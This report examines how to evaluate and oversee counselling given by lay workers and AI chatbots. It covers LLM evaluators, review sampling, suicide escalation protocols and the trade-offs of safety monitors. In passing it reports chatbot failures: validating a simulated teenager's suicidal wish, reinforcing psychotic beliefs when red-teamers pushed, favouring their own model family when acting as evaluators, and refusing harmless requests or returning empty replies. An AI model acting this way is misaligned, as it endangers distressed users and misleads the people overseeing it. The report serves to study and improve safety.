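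Part of the difference may come from averaging several peers' ratings of each session. If four peers' scores each varied as much as an expert's but were uncorrelated, averaging them would halve the standard deviation to 0.25. But the peers did agree to some extent, so averaging should have narrowed the spread less than that. Peers may also have avoided giving low marks to a colleague who would soon be rating them. Singla and colleagues think this is unlikely because the highest scores rose over time, but that is weak evidence about the lowest scores.

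Peer rating still has clear advantages. The counsellors preferred it, and some complained of "too much criticism" from experts. It also gets several people to listen closely to a whole session every week. It seems a good way to teach counsellors and to track a programme's average quality. An expert should also listen to some recordings that the peers thought were fine, to find the dangerous sessions.

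### How an automated evaluator works

An automated evaluator rates transcripts roughly as the Goa raters rated recordings. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes how one was built in four steps for cognitive behavioural therapy with people who had schizophrenia or other illnesses with psychosis.

A rubric turns good practice into questions that a rater can answer. The rubric used here was an existing scale with 60 items in ten categories, such as setting an agenda and reviewing homework. An item scored 1 if the therapist did the right thing and 0 otherwise. Sometimes the right thing was to leave out something unnecessary.

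The model received the transcript and the rubric. The best results came from a fairly small model that handled six items at a time. It first picked out the relevant passages, then compared them with each item, then gave a score. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising good and bad practice, was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When the same model scored all 60 items at once, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.61.

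To compare the model's scores with clinicians', two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions between them, including ten that both rated. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.71 between the two experts and 0.46 between the model and the experts.

**Recalibrating.** The sessions that experts had rated also showed whether the model was too lenient or too strict on average. The team used this to correct its results for 288 sessions that no expert had rated:

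corrected average = model's average on the unrated sessions + (experts' average − model's average on the expert-rated sessions)

For example, a model might pass 80% of items in the unrated sessions. If it passes 82% in the expert-rated sessions and the experts pass 72%, its scores are 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected average is 70%. The best set-up needed a correction of about one percentage point. Another model's scores were too high by roughly a quarter of the scale when it had to give its score before its reasons.

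Recalibration corrects the average but cannot show which sessions the model got wrong. A clinic could use the corrected average to see whether its therapists were improving as a group, but it should not discipline a therapist over one score. Pillai and colleagues warn against using the system to make decisions about competence, employment or patient care without human review.

The team also ran the evaluator on 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which the same therapist gave some patients cognitive behavioural therapy and others only supportive contact. The therapy sessions scored higher on all five specific skills, significantly on four. That is encouraging, but an evaluator could distinguish the two kinds of session by detecting whether anyone mentioned homework, which is much easier than telling a skilled session from a clumsy one.

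### Agreement with clinicians

Other teams have built evaluators for conversations in which an AI is the therapist. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had language models play both therapist and patient in 116 short dialogues. Clinicians and an evaluator scored 11 therapy skills and marked four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a suicide-safety evaluation called VERA-MH on 90 conversations between general chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians rated each conversation.

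| Study | Conversations | Evaluator with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues | Human therapists, real patients | 0.46 (kappa) | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, skills | AI therapists, simulated patients | 0.56 (rank correlation) | 0.58 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Chatbots, simulated users | 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.77 |

The three measures differ, so figures are safer to compare within a row than between rows. In the last row, 0.81 is the evaluator's agreement with the clinicians' consensus, in which the majority outvotes one clinician's mistake. The 0.77 compares individual clinicians, without a majority to correct their mistakes, so the higher figure does not show that the evaluator was a better judge than a clinician.

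To reach that agreement, Bentley and colleagues had the clinicians train together, gave them a form with 30 narrowly defined items, and checked their consistency after every 30 conversations in case their standards were drifting. The most harmful behaviour in each area of safety sets the rating for that area, much as one harmful act puts a trainee at level 1 in EQUIP. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes part of the good agreement between the evaluator and human experts to narrower questions and a fixed order. However, an evaluator using narrow questions will probably overlook kinds of harm that no question covers.

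The study has other limitations. The researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, a mental health company. The 90 conversations came from only ten user profiles, and the clinicians had mixed opinions about how realistic the simulated users were. The result is good evidence that a model can apply this rubric to this kind of conversation. It is less certain how well the model would do with real users, who may hint at suicide in ways that no profile includes.

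Evaluators often find most of the harm but raise many false alarms. The evaluator in *TherapyGym* caught, on average, 90% of the unsafe behaviour that clinicians had marked. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harm it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 0.55. Together, these figures suggest that more than half of its alarms were false.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 100 dialogues between clients and counsellors. Its evaluator caught 92% to 95% of the dialogues that experts considered harmful and matched the experts' judgments 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the dialogues seem to have been harmful, so an evaluator that labelled every dialogue harmful would also have matched the experts most of the time. False alarms are acceptable if the evaluator only selects which dialogues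 a person reads next, but they would be a serious problem if it could end a conversation by itself.

### Blind spots

Evaluators can easily overrate warmth. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three experts and four language models rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. On a five-point scale, the models rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) describes an evaluator that accepted stock phrases as empathy and gave replies credit for exploring a person's concerns when they had asked nothing about them. Such an evaluator could give high marks to a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say.

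The models in the Badawi study were better at ranking chatbots than at scoring them, at least for how much guidance and information the replies gave. But the rankings used each chatbot's average over 1,000 conversations, so they have the same limitation as the averages in Goa. In *Mind Companion* (2026), an evaluator also put responses in roughly the same order as experts, although it gave one model an overall score of 6.65 and the experts gave it 5.30. That comparison used only ten pairs of responses. A developer could reasonably use such an evaluator to choose between two versions of a tool, but should not use its raw score to decide whether a tool is good enough.

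Even the Badawi study's rankings were unreliable for safety. One reason may be that the experts gave every chatbot an average safety score of at least 4.46 out of 5, which left little difference to detect.

High agreement between evaluators can also be misleading. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models rate 3,000 chatbot messages. The models' agreement on whether the tone was consistent looked excellent, at 0.81, but only because all three gave nearly every message a 4 or a 5. Their agreement on empathy was just 0.24.

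One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave messages from its own model family an average score of 4.14, while the other two gave the same messages an average of 3.16. It also marked 9.7% of replies in crisis situations as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. A developer that uses one model both to write replies and to evaluate them could easily miss that model's faults.

Averaging several evaluators' scores does not solve this. If two evaluators give a reply 1 out of 5 and a third gives it 5, the average is 2.3, which would clear a pass mark of 2 even though two evaluators thought the reply was dangerous. For safety, it makes more sense to have a person review a reply whenever any evaluator fails it, despite the extra false alarms.

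Keeman and Keeman built their own evaluator partly to correct these problems, so they have an interest in finding them. The human ratings they used as a standard came from a single psychologist, who had helped design the rating scale. But the disagreements between the three models do not depend on the psychologist. The models agreed well (0.80) on the simpler yes-or-no question of whether the conversation contained a crisis that needed a person.

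An evaluator may also become less reliable once a developer uses its scores to train a model. Huang and colleagues used theirs to train a small AI therapist. Before training, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 38% according to both the evaluator and the clinicians. Afterwards, it was 13% according to the evaluator and 20% according to the clinicians. The therapist had improved, but perhaps by less than the evaluator's scores suggested. With 20 dialogues before and 20 after, the difference could be chance. It would still be prudent to keep at least one evaluator and some clinicians out of training.

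Since these studies, developers have released stronger models, which may be better evaluators. A service that wants to rely on one should repeat the comparison with clinicians on its own conversations.

### How many conversations to read

Reviewers can also look for faults by reading conversations at random. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations and the reviewers read n of them, the chance of finding at least one example is:

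1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each conversation has a 1 − p chance of being free of the fault. The chance that all n conversations are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the fault occurs | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at 100 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | About 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 30 days |
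| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 300 days |

Each day, the hypothetical service has 10,000 conversations and gives about one seriously harmful reply. Reviewers might need 300 days to find the first such reply, and by then about 300 users would have received one. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only three in four, they would need about 40,000 reviews, or 400 days, to find the rarest fault.

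An evaluator can shorten the search by choosing which conversations people read. Suppose it flags 2% of conversations, or 200 a day, and these include 80% of the harmful replies. One in 250 flagged conversations then contains a harmful reply, compared with one in 10,000 overall. Reviewers need to read about 750 flagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful reply, which takes seven or eight days at the same pace.

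The other 20% of harmful replies never reach the reviewers, however many flagged conversations they read. The reviewers would also have no way of knowing whether the evaluator was missing 20% or 60% of harmful replies. If it missed every case of one kind, such as dangerous advice about stopping medication, the service could easily conclude that the problem did not exist.

A random sample can reveal such a gap because the evaluator does not affect which conversations are in it. The service could divide its 100 daily reviews into 80 flagged conversations and 20 random ones. Reviewers would still have a 95% chance of finding a harmful reply among the flagged conversations within about nine days. If the evaluator always missed a fault that occurs in one conversation in 200, reviewers would probably find it in the random sample within a month.

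Reading randomly chosen conversations is a poor way to find the rarest harmful replies that the evaluator misses. In this example, missed harmful replies occur in about one unflagged conversation in 49,000, so reviewers reading 100 a day would need four years for a 95% chance of finding one. The service therefore also needs complaints from users, reports from clinicians and a second evaluator built on a different company's model. It can also mix simulated harmful conversations with real ones and count how many the evaluator flags, although this tests only for faults that someone has already thought of.

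Programmes with human counsellors face the same choice on a smaller scale. The SHARE team in India chose recordings that covered every counsellor, which is a good way to give everyone feedback. But a hand-picked sample cannot reliably show how often something goes wrong. A programme can get some of both benefits by adding random recordings, as in the trial that Rabie and colleagues describe.

### Faults that build up slowly

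Some faults are visible only across several replies. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot reasonably says that this sounds frightening. An hour later it is helping him keep a log of suspicious cars, and the following week it refers to "the surveillance" as a fact. A reviewer who saw only one of these replies might find it kind, or at worst careless, and miss the harm done as the chatbot increasingly agrees with a belief that is probably false.

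Most of the evaluators described above would have little chance of catching this. Badawi and colleagues tested replies to single messages, the dialogues in *TherapyGym* had ten turns, and Bentley and colleagues stopped conversations at 20. Pillai and colleagues used full hour-long sessions but scored each separately. None of these studies tested an evaluator on a fault that developed over several sessions.

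*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested evaluators on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. According to Keeman and Keeman, the best evaluator reached a kappa of 0.75 with human raters overall, but only 0.34 on a criterion called "Embellishes". If, as the name suggests, this criterion covers replies that add detail to a delusion, the evaluator was weakest on the behaviour that matters here. Replies that gradually come to agree with a user also tend to sound warm, and evaluators overrate warmth.

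An evaluator could look for the change directly by rating, for example, every twentieth reply from 0 to 4 on how far the chatbot treats the user's belief as true. A rise from 1 to 3 would send the conversation to a reviewer, even if no single reply was bad enough to trigger an alert. These ratings would need to be compared separately with clinicians' ratings, and clinicians may disagree about where sympathy ends and endorsement begins.

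Sampling has to change too. If reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, the chance that they read two particular conversations by the same user is one in 10,000, so they will almost never read both last week's conversation and this week's. To find slow drift, a service should choose users at random and read each one's conversations in order. Reading 30 conversations by one user would take about three hours at the invented service's reading speed, so reviewers could cover very few people.

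Supervisors of lay counsellors can miss drift for the same reason. A counsellor who gradually becomes a patient's closest friend may sound appropriate in the one recording anyone hears. But the counsellor usually discusses the same patient with the supervisor several times during treatment, so the supervisor has some chance of noticing that the counsellor's account has changed.

### The privacy cost of review

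Reading all of one person's conversations is also the most intrusive kind of review. Transcripts can contain accounts of abuse, affairs, crimes and suicidal thoughts, often involving relatives who never consented. Users who expect a stranger to read what they write may leave out the thing they most need help with. The women in Pakistan who refused recording could still receive treatment, but a chatbot that stores every conversation by default does not offer its users that choice.

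Pillai and colleagues show how a service can reduce the exposure of private information. They transcribed the sessions on their own computers, used software to remove identifying details, and kept only the edited text. They also ran the evaluator locally, so no outside company received the transcripts. Keeman and Keeman designed their evaluator to run locally for the same reason.

These protections can make sessions harder to evaluate. Without the audio, an evaluator cannot hear whether a therapist sounded sympathetic or bored, and some items on the rubric depend on tone. Removing names and places can also remove details the evaluator needs, and it does not guarantee anonymity, because a long enough story can identify someone without naming them. The risk of identification grows when a reviewer reads one user's conversations together, which is necessary to detect slow drift.

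Letting users opt out of human review is fairer to them but weakens the random sample, since people who opt out may have different problems from those who stay in. As a compromise, software running on the service's own computers could check every conversation, while people read only the flagged ones and a small random sample. Users would know about this sampling in advance. Reviewers could start with the relevant passage and open the full history only when they need it, and the service could record each time they do. The service could also store names and contact details separately from the transcripts, so that reviewers do not see them but staff can still reach a user in danger.

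## Escalation from counsellor or AI tool to clinician

Reviewing transcripts is too slow to help a patient who says she has bought pills and plans to take them tonight. Someone with more training or authority needs to hear about it before she goes home or closes the app. Lay-counsellor programmes write down in advance how this should happen, and a complete protocol has six parts. Sardana, Oo and colleagues (2026), in *A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical health conditions*, describe one for displaced people from Myanmar living in Thailand:

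- Trigger: the event that starts the protocol. The counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts in every session, and having such thoughts is enough to start it.
- Immediate action: what the counsellor does before the patient leaves. Four more questions establish whether the patient has only thoughts of suicide (low risk), also a plan or method (medium), or also the means to carry it out (high). The two of them then spend 20 to 30 minutes on a safety plan.
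- Recipient: the person who takes on the case, in this programme the counsellor's supervisor.
- Time limit: how soon the recipient must know. At medium or high risk, the counsellor contacts the supervisor while the patient is still there. At low risk, the end of the session is soon enough.
- Handover: the exchange in which the recipient learns the facts and accepts responsibility. The counsellor records the risk level within 24 hours, the supervisor reviews the record, and they discuss the safety plan at their weekly meeting.
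- Follow-up: later contact to find out whether the patient is safe. Counsellors check daily on people at elevated risk and visit those they can't reach by phone.

A weakness in one part of the escalation process can make the others useless. Even a very sensitive trigger won't protect a patient if the supervisor's phone is switched off and the counsellor has nobody else to call.

### Red flags on the Friendship Bench

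Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench shows how much an escalation protocol depends on the clinicians who receive referrals. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the 2007 pilot, in which 948 people visited the bench and 395 reached the symptom cut-off, which was then 8 out of 14. A nurse assessed the risk of those 395, and the 33 she judged suicidal or severely depressed went to a psychologist or psychiatrist instead of a lay worker.

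The plan for expanding to 60 clinics in Harare replaced the nurse's first assessment with a rule. In *Scaling up interventions for depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Chibanda, Verhey and colleagues, 2016), a "red flag" is a symptom score of 11 or more, or a yes to the question about suicidal thoughts. A patient with either one goes immediately to the lay worker's supervisor or to a team of a doctor, a nurse and a clinical psychologist. The supervisor or team screens the patient again with the PHQ-9. If that confirms depression, the patient gets medication and problem-solving therapy locally, or the staff consult a specialist online.

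The cutoff score of 11 looks too low to identify emergencies. In the pilot, the people lay workers went on to treat averaged 11.3, and the 33 high-risk patients averaged 11.8. The rule would probably have flagged more than half of the people the nurse considered safe to treat. The direct question about suicide is probably a better guide to who is in danger.

In a rural version of the programme, village health workers sent women with red flags to the local clinic or discussed them with the district mental health nurse. *The Friendship Bench as a brief psychological intervention with peer support* (Fernando, Brown and colleagues, 2021) reports that three of 27 women had a red flag. The health workers' own supervisor was a nurse without mental health expertise, so the arrangement depended on the district nurse.

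*‘Opening up the mind’* (Abas, Bowers and colleagues, 2016) examined the original clinics in routine use, when escalation was less common than in the pilot. The pilot's nurse and psychologist had left, and the psychiatrist came monthly instead of weekly. In the 656 visits with referral records in 2013, lay workers took 228 cases to their supervisor for advice or further assessment and sent four patients to the psychiatrist. Patients averaged about two visits each, so roughly 1% of them were sent to the psychiatrist, compared with 3.5% of everyone who visited the bench in the pilot.

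Lay workers probably referred fewer people because there was hardly anyone to refer them to, rather than because suicidal patients had become that much rarer, although records were missing for nearly half of the year's visits. The supervisor who received the 228 cases said she had no support of her own with challenging clients. One lay worker asked for training in how to respond to a suicidal person, for fear of going to jail if someone died.

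### Escalation when treatment doesn't work

Patients who are in no immediate danger may also need a clinician. In Goa's Healthy Activity Program, counsellors could add up to two sessions, for a maximum of eight, if a patient had not improved enough. If the patient still did not respond, the counsellor referred them to specialist care, according to Weobong, Weiss and colleagues (2017) in *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*.

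This rule keeps counsellors from repeating a treatment that isn't helping. But eight weekly sessions take two months, and a patient who drops out never reaches the end of treatment. Under a similar rule in the Friendship Bench pilot, patients who had not improved by the sixth session went to a nurse counsellor. In routine use between 2010 and 2014, 48% of patients came only once, and about 6% had four or more sessions at the clinic benches. Even allowing for unrecorded home sessions, a rule that takes effect at session six would have missed most patients. Programmes also need a check partway through treatment and a rule for missed appointments.

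### How many people the protocols flagged

Several trials have published figures for their risk protocols. *Assessing suicidality during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Landrum, Akiba and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol that research assistants in Malawi carried out by phone. *Implementation of a school-based risk management protocol* (Kahi, Memba and colleagues, 2025) covers Shamiri's work in Kenyan schools. *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* describes a British trial that used trained researchers and an automatic alert from its database.

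| Programme | People seen or screened | Flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, pilot | 948 | 33 | All referred to a psychologist or psychiatrist |
| Thailand | 224 | 13 | All assessed: 9 low, 2 medium and 2 high risk |
| Malawi | 602 | 15 | All assessed, with follow-up until the risk had passed |
| Kenya | 76,855 | 977 | 222 entered the risk protocol, and 7 of them had an outside mental health referral |
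| Britain | 780 | 41 | 40 assessed by phone: 24 low, 16 medium and none high risk |

The Kenyan rate, 1.3%, is the lowest, although the protocol also covers abuse, bullying and drug use. Staff in Malawi and Thailand asked everyone about suicide, while Shamiri relied on lay providers to notice distress or on students to ask for help, so the lay providers probably missed some students. Rates also depend on the population. *Readiness of Allied Professionals to Join the Mental Health Workforce* describes a pilot with unaccompanied refugee minors in which 48% had suicidal thoughts or plans. When suicidal thoughts are that common, the counsellors have to be able to ask about suicide themselves, even though a specialist service does the full risk assessment.

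Malawi's protocol gives the most exact rules for follow-up. Research assistants phoned people at high risk every day, those at moderate risk every three days and everyone else weekly. A coordinator and a psychiatrist reviewed each case every week, and the team closed it only when they agreed that the risk had passed. This took two weeks on average. A third of the people flagged had also screened positive in the previous six months, so risk could return after a case was closed.

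Shamiri has three levels: lay providers, caseworkers with some mental health training, and clinical experts. An expert who checked the 222 case files agreed with the caseworker's risk rating in 78% of them. About three-quarters of the errors overestimated the risk, which is the safer error, but caseworkers rated the risk too low for about a dozen students. The expert also found 23 students who did not meet the threshold for any risk.

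Of the remaining 199 cases, 56 had no recorded outcome. Kahi and colleagues report that 60% of high-risk students moved to a lower level, or 81% if cases without a recorded outcome are excluded. The higher figure assumes that the students in those cases did as well as the others, which is doubtful.

There were no suicides or attempts during the six-month study in Malawi, but with 15 people flagged, there might have been none even without the protocol. None of these studies compared people who had a protocol with similar people who did not. They therefore show that lay workers can carry out the steps, but don't show whether the steps prevent suicide. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that risk levels are poor predictors of who will attempt suicide, but defend their protocol as a way to make decisions consistent and get a supervisor involved.

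### Where there is no specialist

Zimbabwe had eight psychiatrists for 13 million people when Chibanda and colleagues planned the expansion. Where psychiatrists are this scarce, none may be available for the last step of the protocol, and the lay programme has to continue caring for the patient.

In Thailand, counsellors and their supervisors did most of the follow-up themselves. A 66-year-old widow told her counsellor that she planned to kill herself with sleeping pills or a knife, and knew where to buy the pills. Her safety plan was for her daughter to keep watch and the counsellor to phone twice a day. After a week her risk had fallen to low, but the counsellor kept checking on her every three days for the rest of the month. Another woman, who had attempted suicide four years earlier, did see a psychiatrist, while her husband removed dangerous items from the home and relatives kept watch.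 For patients without family support, counsellors brought in community health workers.

This takes so much work per patient that a lay counsellor could manage only a few patients at a time. It also depends on relatives, who may be unreliable or part of the problem. In Malawi, research assistants sometimes couldn't tell whether a contact person was hiding information about harmful items at home, and some contacts would not pass the phone to the patient.

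Sending people to a clinic can also fail. In Malawi, some participants' nearest clinics lacked the services they needed, so they had to weigh the cost of travelling to a district hospital. Landrum and colleagues report that poor care after a referral damaged trust between patients and staff. In Kenya, three high-risk students went home with instructions for their guardians to get them treatment before they returned to school, but this did not provide them with a clinician.

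A programme can at least prepare for the lack of psychiatrists. *Integrating safety planning, problem-solving therapy and peer support for suicide prevention* describes a safety plan card for young people with HIV in Malawi that lists a named doctor or nurse, the counsellor, a youth hotline and the hospital's emergency line. Its designers left out the word "suicide" so that anyone who found the card would not learn why the young person carried it.

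### Escalation by an AI tool

In an AI counselling tool, the trigger is usually a safety monitor. After each message, the monitor reads the new text, and ideally the earlier conversation, and estimates how likely it is that the user is in danger. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the tool can do one or more of four things:

- Check in, for example by asking directly whether the user is thinking of suicide.
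- Show crisis contacts, such as a hotline number.
- Pause the conversation.
- Alert a person, who can join the conversation or phone the user.

The first three can happen within seconds, but only an alert brings in someone with more authority. Pausing can prevent a harmful reply, but it may leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The difference between showing a number and arranging a handover becomes clear when each is set beside the Thai protocol:

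| Part | Counsellor in Thailand | AI tool that shows a hotline | AI tool that alerts a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Patient's answer to a direct question | Safety monitor | Safety monitor |
| Immediate action | Risk questions and a safety plan | Message with a number | Direct question, with the number as a backup |
| Recipient | Supervisor | Nobody, unless the user calls | Clinician on duty |
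| Time limit | During the session at medium or high risk | None | Set in advance, for example five minutes |
| Handover | Supervisor reviews the case | None | Clinician confirms taking the case |
| Follow-up | Daily checks | None | Clinician contacts the user again |

The last column describes a hypothetical design. Its most important feature is that the clinician must confirm. If nobody confirms within five minutes, the software should alert someone else, just as the Malawian research assistants went from the patient to the contact person and then to the study coordinator.

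A hotline number is still useful because some people will call it, and it may be all that an anonymous service can offer. But the person in crisis has to find the energy to call, explain everything again and perhaps wait. An Australian survey of men, *Positive strategies men regularly use to prevent and manage depression*, offered a call-back from the crisis service Lifeline to those who reported severe depression, current suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the past month. If they left their contact details, Lifeline would phone them and assess the risk. Men whose last attempt was longer ago received only the crisis-line details. The call-back made someone at Lifeline, rather than the man in crisis, responsible for making contact.

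A handover also requires information that many chatbots do not have. Under Malawi's protocol, research assistants must confirm where the patient is and whether anyone is nearby, and the British researchers could phone 40 of their 41 flagged participants because the trial had their contact details. A clinician alerted about an anonymous user can talk to them in the chat, but cannot send help if the user stops replying. Purpose-built tools should therefore ask for a location and phone number before the first conversation, and explain when staff would use them.

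### How chatbots respond to crises

Chatbots did poorly in early tests of how they respond to crises. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026) describes a study of 29 AI chatbot agents in which none met the initial criteria for an adequate response to simulated suicide risk. About half were marginal and the rest were inadequate. They commonly failed to provide emergency contact information. Newer models usually do provide it, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

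According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a 2025 RAND study found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions of very high or very low risk but varied on those in between. Some also refused harmless requests. Gemini did not directly answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

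Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge urgency. They wrote 112 cases covering suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. Each chatbot read a message containing all the relevant facts and chose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care.

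The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. In these cases they often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. This could be dangerous in psychosis, where a person may be at great risk without wanting to die. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so a service could not have found them by checking the model's stated confidence.

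False alarms were far more common, with chatbots rating the case as too urgent in 97% of their errors. They correctly classified only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also found the task difficult, and any two of them chose the same level for a case 63% of the time. The test was easier than real life in one respect, since users rarely put every relevant fact in their first message.

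Models are better at recognising a crisis than at doing what should follow. In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues gave 25 models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians had listed what a good reply to each should contain, and a panel of three language models scored the replies. The median model satisfied 71% of the weighted criteria and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88%.

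In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. If that sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised. In a fifth of the incomplete multi-turn conversations, however, the model had mentioned help earlier and left it out of its final reply.

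The models were better at avoiding harm (median score 94.5%) than at calming people down (46%). Average scores barely changed as the danger grew, from 70% when the user was planning self-harm to 72% when the user was already acting. Longer replies tended to score higher, which may explain some of the gap between models, but a distressed person might not read 700 words.

A reply that includes the right crisis line number can still do harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) presents conversations between a simulated suicidal teenage girl and four chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, with no referral. Grok 4.3 validated her suicidal thoughts but also gave her crisis lines, so its replies would pass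 a test that checked only for a hotline number. The paper presents only one conversation with each chatbot, which is too few to show which is safest.

Rein and colleagues also collected 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get one small Gemini model to behave unsafely. They succeeded in 18, and in 10 of these the model reinforced psychotic beliefs. These failures suggest that a safety monitor needs to check the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because a user who is gradually losing touch with reality may never mention suicide. The results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, since the testers were trying to cause them.

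### Human review and trusted contacts at OpenAI

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot have a clinician follow up every worrying message. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. A team reviewed threats against other people and could refer imminent ones to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

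Under that policy, a threat against a neighbour could reach a human reviewer, while a user who disclosed a plan for suicide was given a phone number, though there are good reasons to keep the police out of most suicidal crises. OpenAI went further for teenagers in September 2025, when it introduced parental controls. If its software detects signs of acute distress in an account linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews the case and can notify the parent. The company had also said it was considering letting users choose a trusted contact for emergencies.

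Human review before a notification should prevent many false alarms, though it adds some delay. Even then, the parent may be asleep or not know what to do, so a notification doesn't ensure that anyone takes over. In a lay programme in Thailand, patients chose people they found suitable and accessible, and the counsellor worked out with them what each person would do. A chatbot provider could similarly ask the contact to agree in advance, send clear instructions with the alert and try someone else if there is no reply. Teenagers also need an alternative to their parents. Shamiri's caseworkers ask about abuse at home, which matters here because an automatic message to a violent father could put a child in more danger.

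### Alerts, misses and false alarms

Even an accurate safety monitor produces mostly false alarms when few users are in danger. The invented service has 10,000 conversations a day, and in 20 of them the user is at serious risk. Suppose its monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the conversations with a user at risk, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly leaves 98% of the others alone. Each day:

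- Of the 20 users at risk, it flags 19 and misses one.
- Of the other 9,980 conversations, it flags 2%, or about 200.

Clinicians therefore get about 219 alerts, of which 19, or 9%, are real. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 36.5 hours, or about six clinicians working six hours a day. By comparison, about 20% of the students flagged by Shamiri's lay providers met the threshold for risk, although that threshold was lower and covered more than suicide.

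Six clinicians have enough hours to handle the alerts, but they may not reach them in time. Suppose alerts arrive at random, day and night, one every six or seven minutes on average. With two clinicians always on duty, standard queueing arithmetic implies that about two-thirds of alerts would have to wait, and the average delay across all alerts would be about 14 minutes. With three, about a quarter would wait, and the average delay would be under two minutes. Keeping three clinicians on duty around the clock takes 12 six-hour shifts a day, twice the number from the simple calculation. Real services also have busy evenings, which would require more shifts.

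The service can change the balance between misses and false alarms by moving the threshold at which the monitor raises an alert. The figures in the first and last rows are invented, like the original ones, but the pattern is general:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts per day | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Clinicians, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
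| Low | 99% | 95% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 499 | 14 |
| Middle | 95% | 98% | 19 | 1 | 200 | 6 |
| High | 80% | 99.5% | 16 | 4 | 50 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds three more people a day and adds 50 false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds four more people every five days and adds about 370 false alarms for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what else the clinicians could do with the time, and on whether they still read each alert carefully when nearly all are false.

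Adding a second check can work better than raising the threshold. Shamiri's caseworkers assess students before involving a clinical expert, and an AI tool could similarly ask a flagged user directly about suicidal thoughts, plans and means. If this cleared 80% of the false alarms but also one of the 19 real ones, clinicians would get 58 alerts a day and the service would miss two people, compared with 66 alerts and four misses at the high threshold. People who are determined to die may deny having suicidal thoughts, so some messages, such as a goodbye note, should go to a clinician whatever the user answers.

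A monitor's real accuracy might be much worse than in this example. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested missed emergencies at about the rate assumed here, but they greatly overrated less urgent cases. If specificity fell to 90%, the service would get about 1,017 alerts a day and need 28 clinicians. Developers therefore need to measure specificity on ordinary conversations from their own users, including people who are sad, angry or writing a crime novel, because a test made up only of crises cannot measure false alarms.

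### The harm of needless interruption

With the middle threshold, the hypothetical service would wrongly flag about 73,000 conversations a year. The harm from a false flag depends on the response. A direct question about suicide does little harm to a user who is not suicidal if the conversation continues. A sudden pause is worse, since it could cut off someone who has just described a rape or a bereavement. An unnecessary call to a parent, an employer or the police could do lasting damage.

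In the *DistressBench* study, one model's content filter caused needless interruptions and still missed the most serious danger. The model returned nothing in 34% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. An agitated user who gets no reply may well conclude that the tool has rejected them. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored these empty replies as safe.

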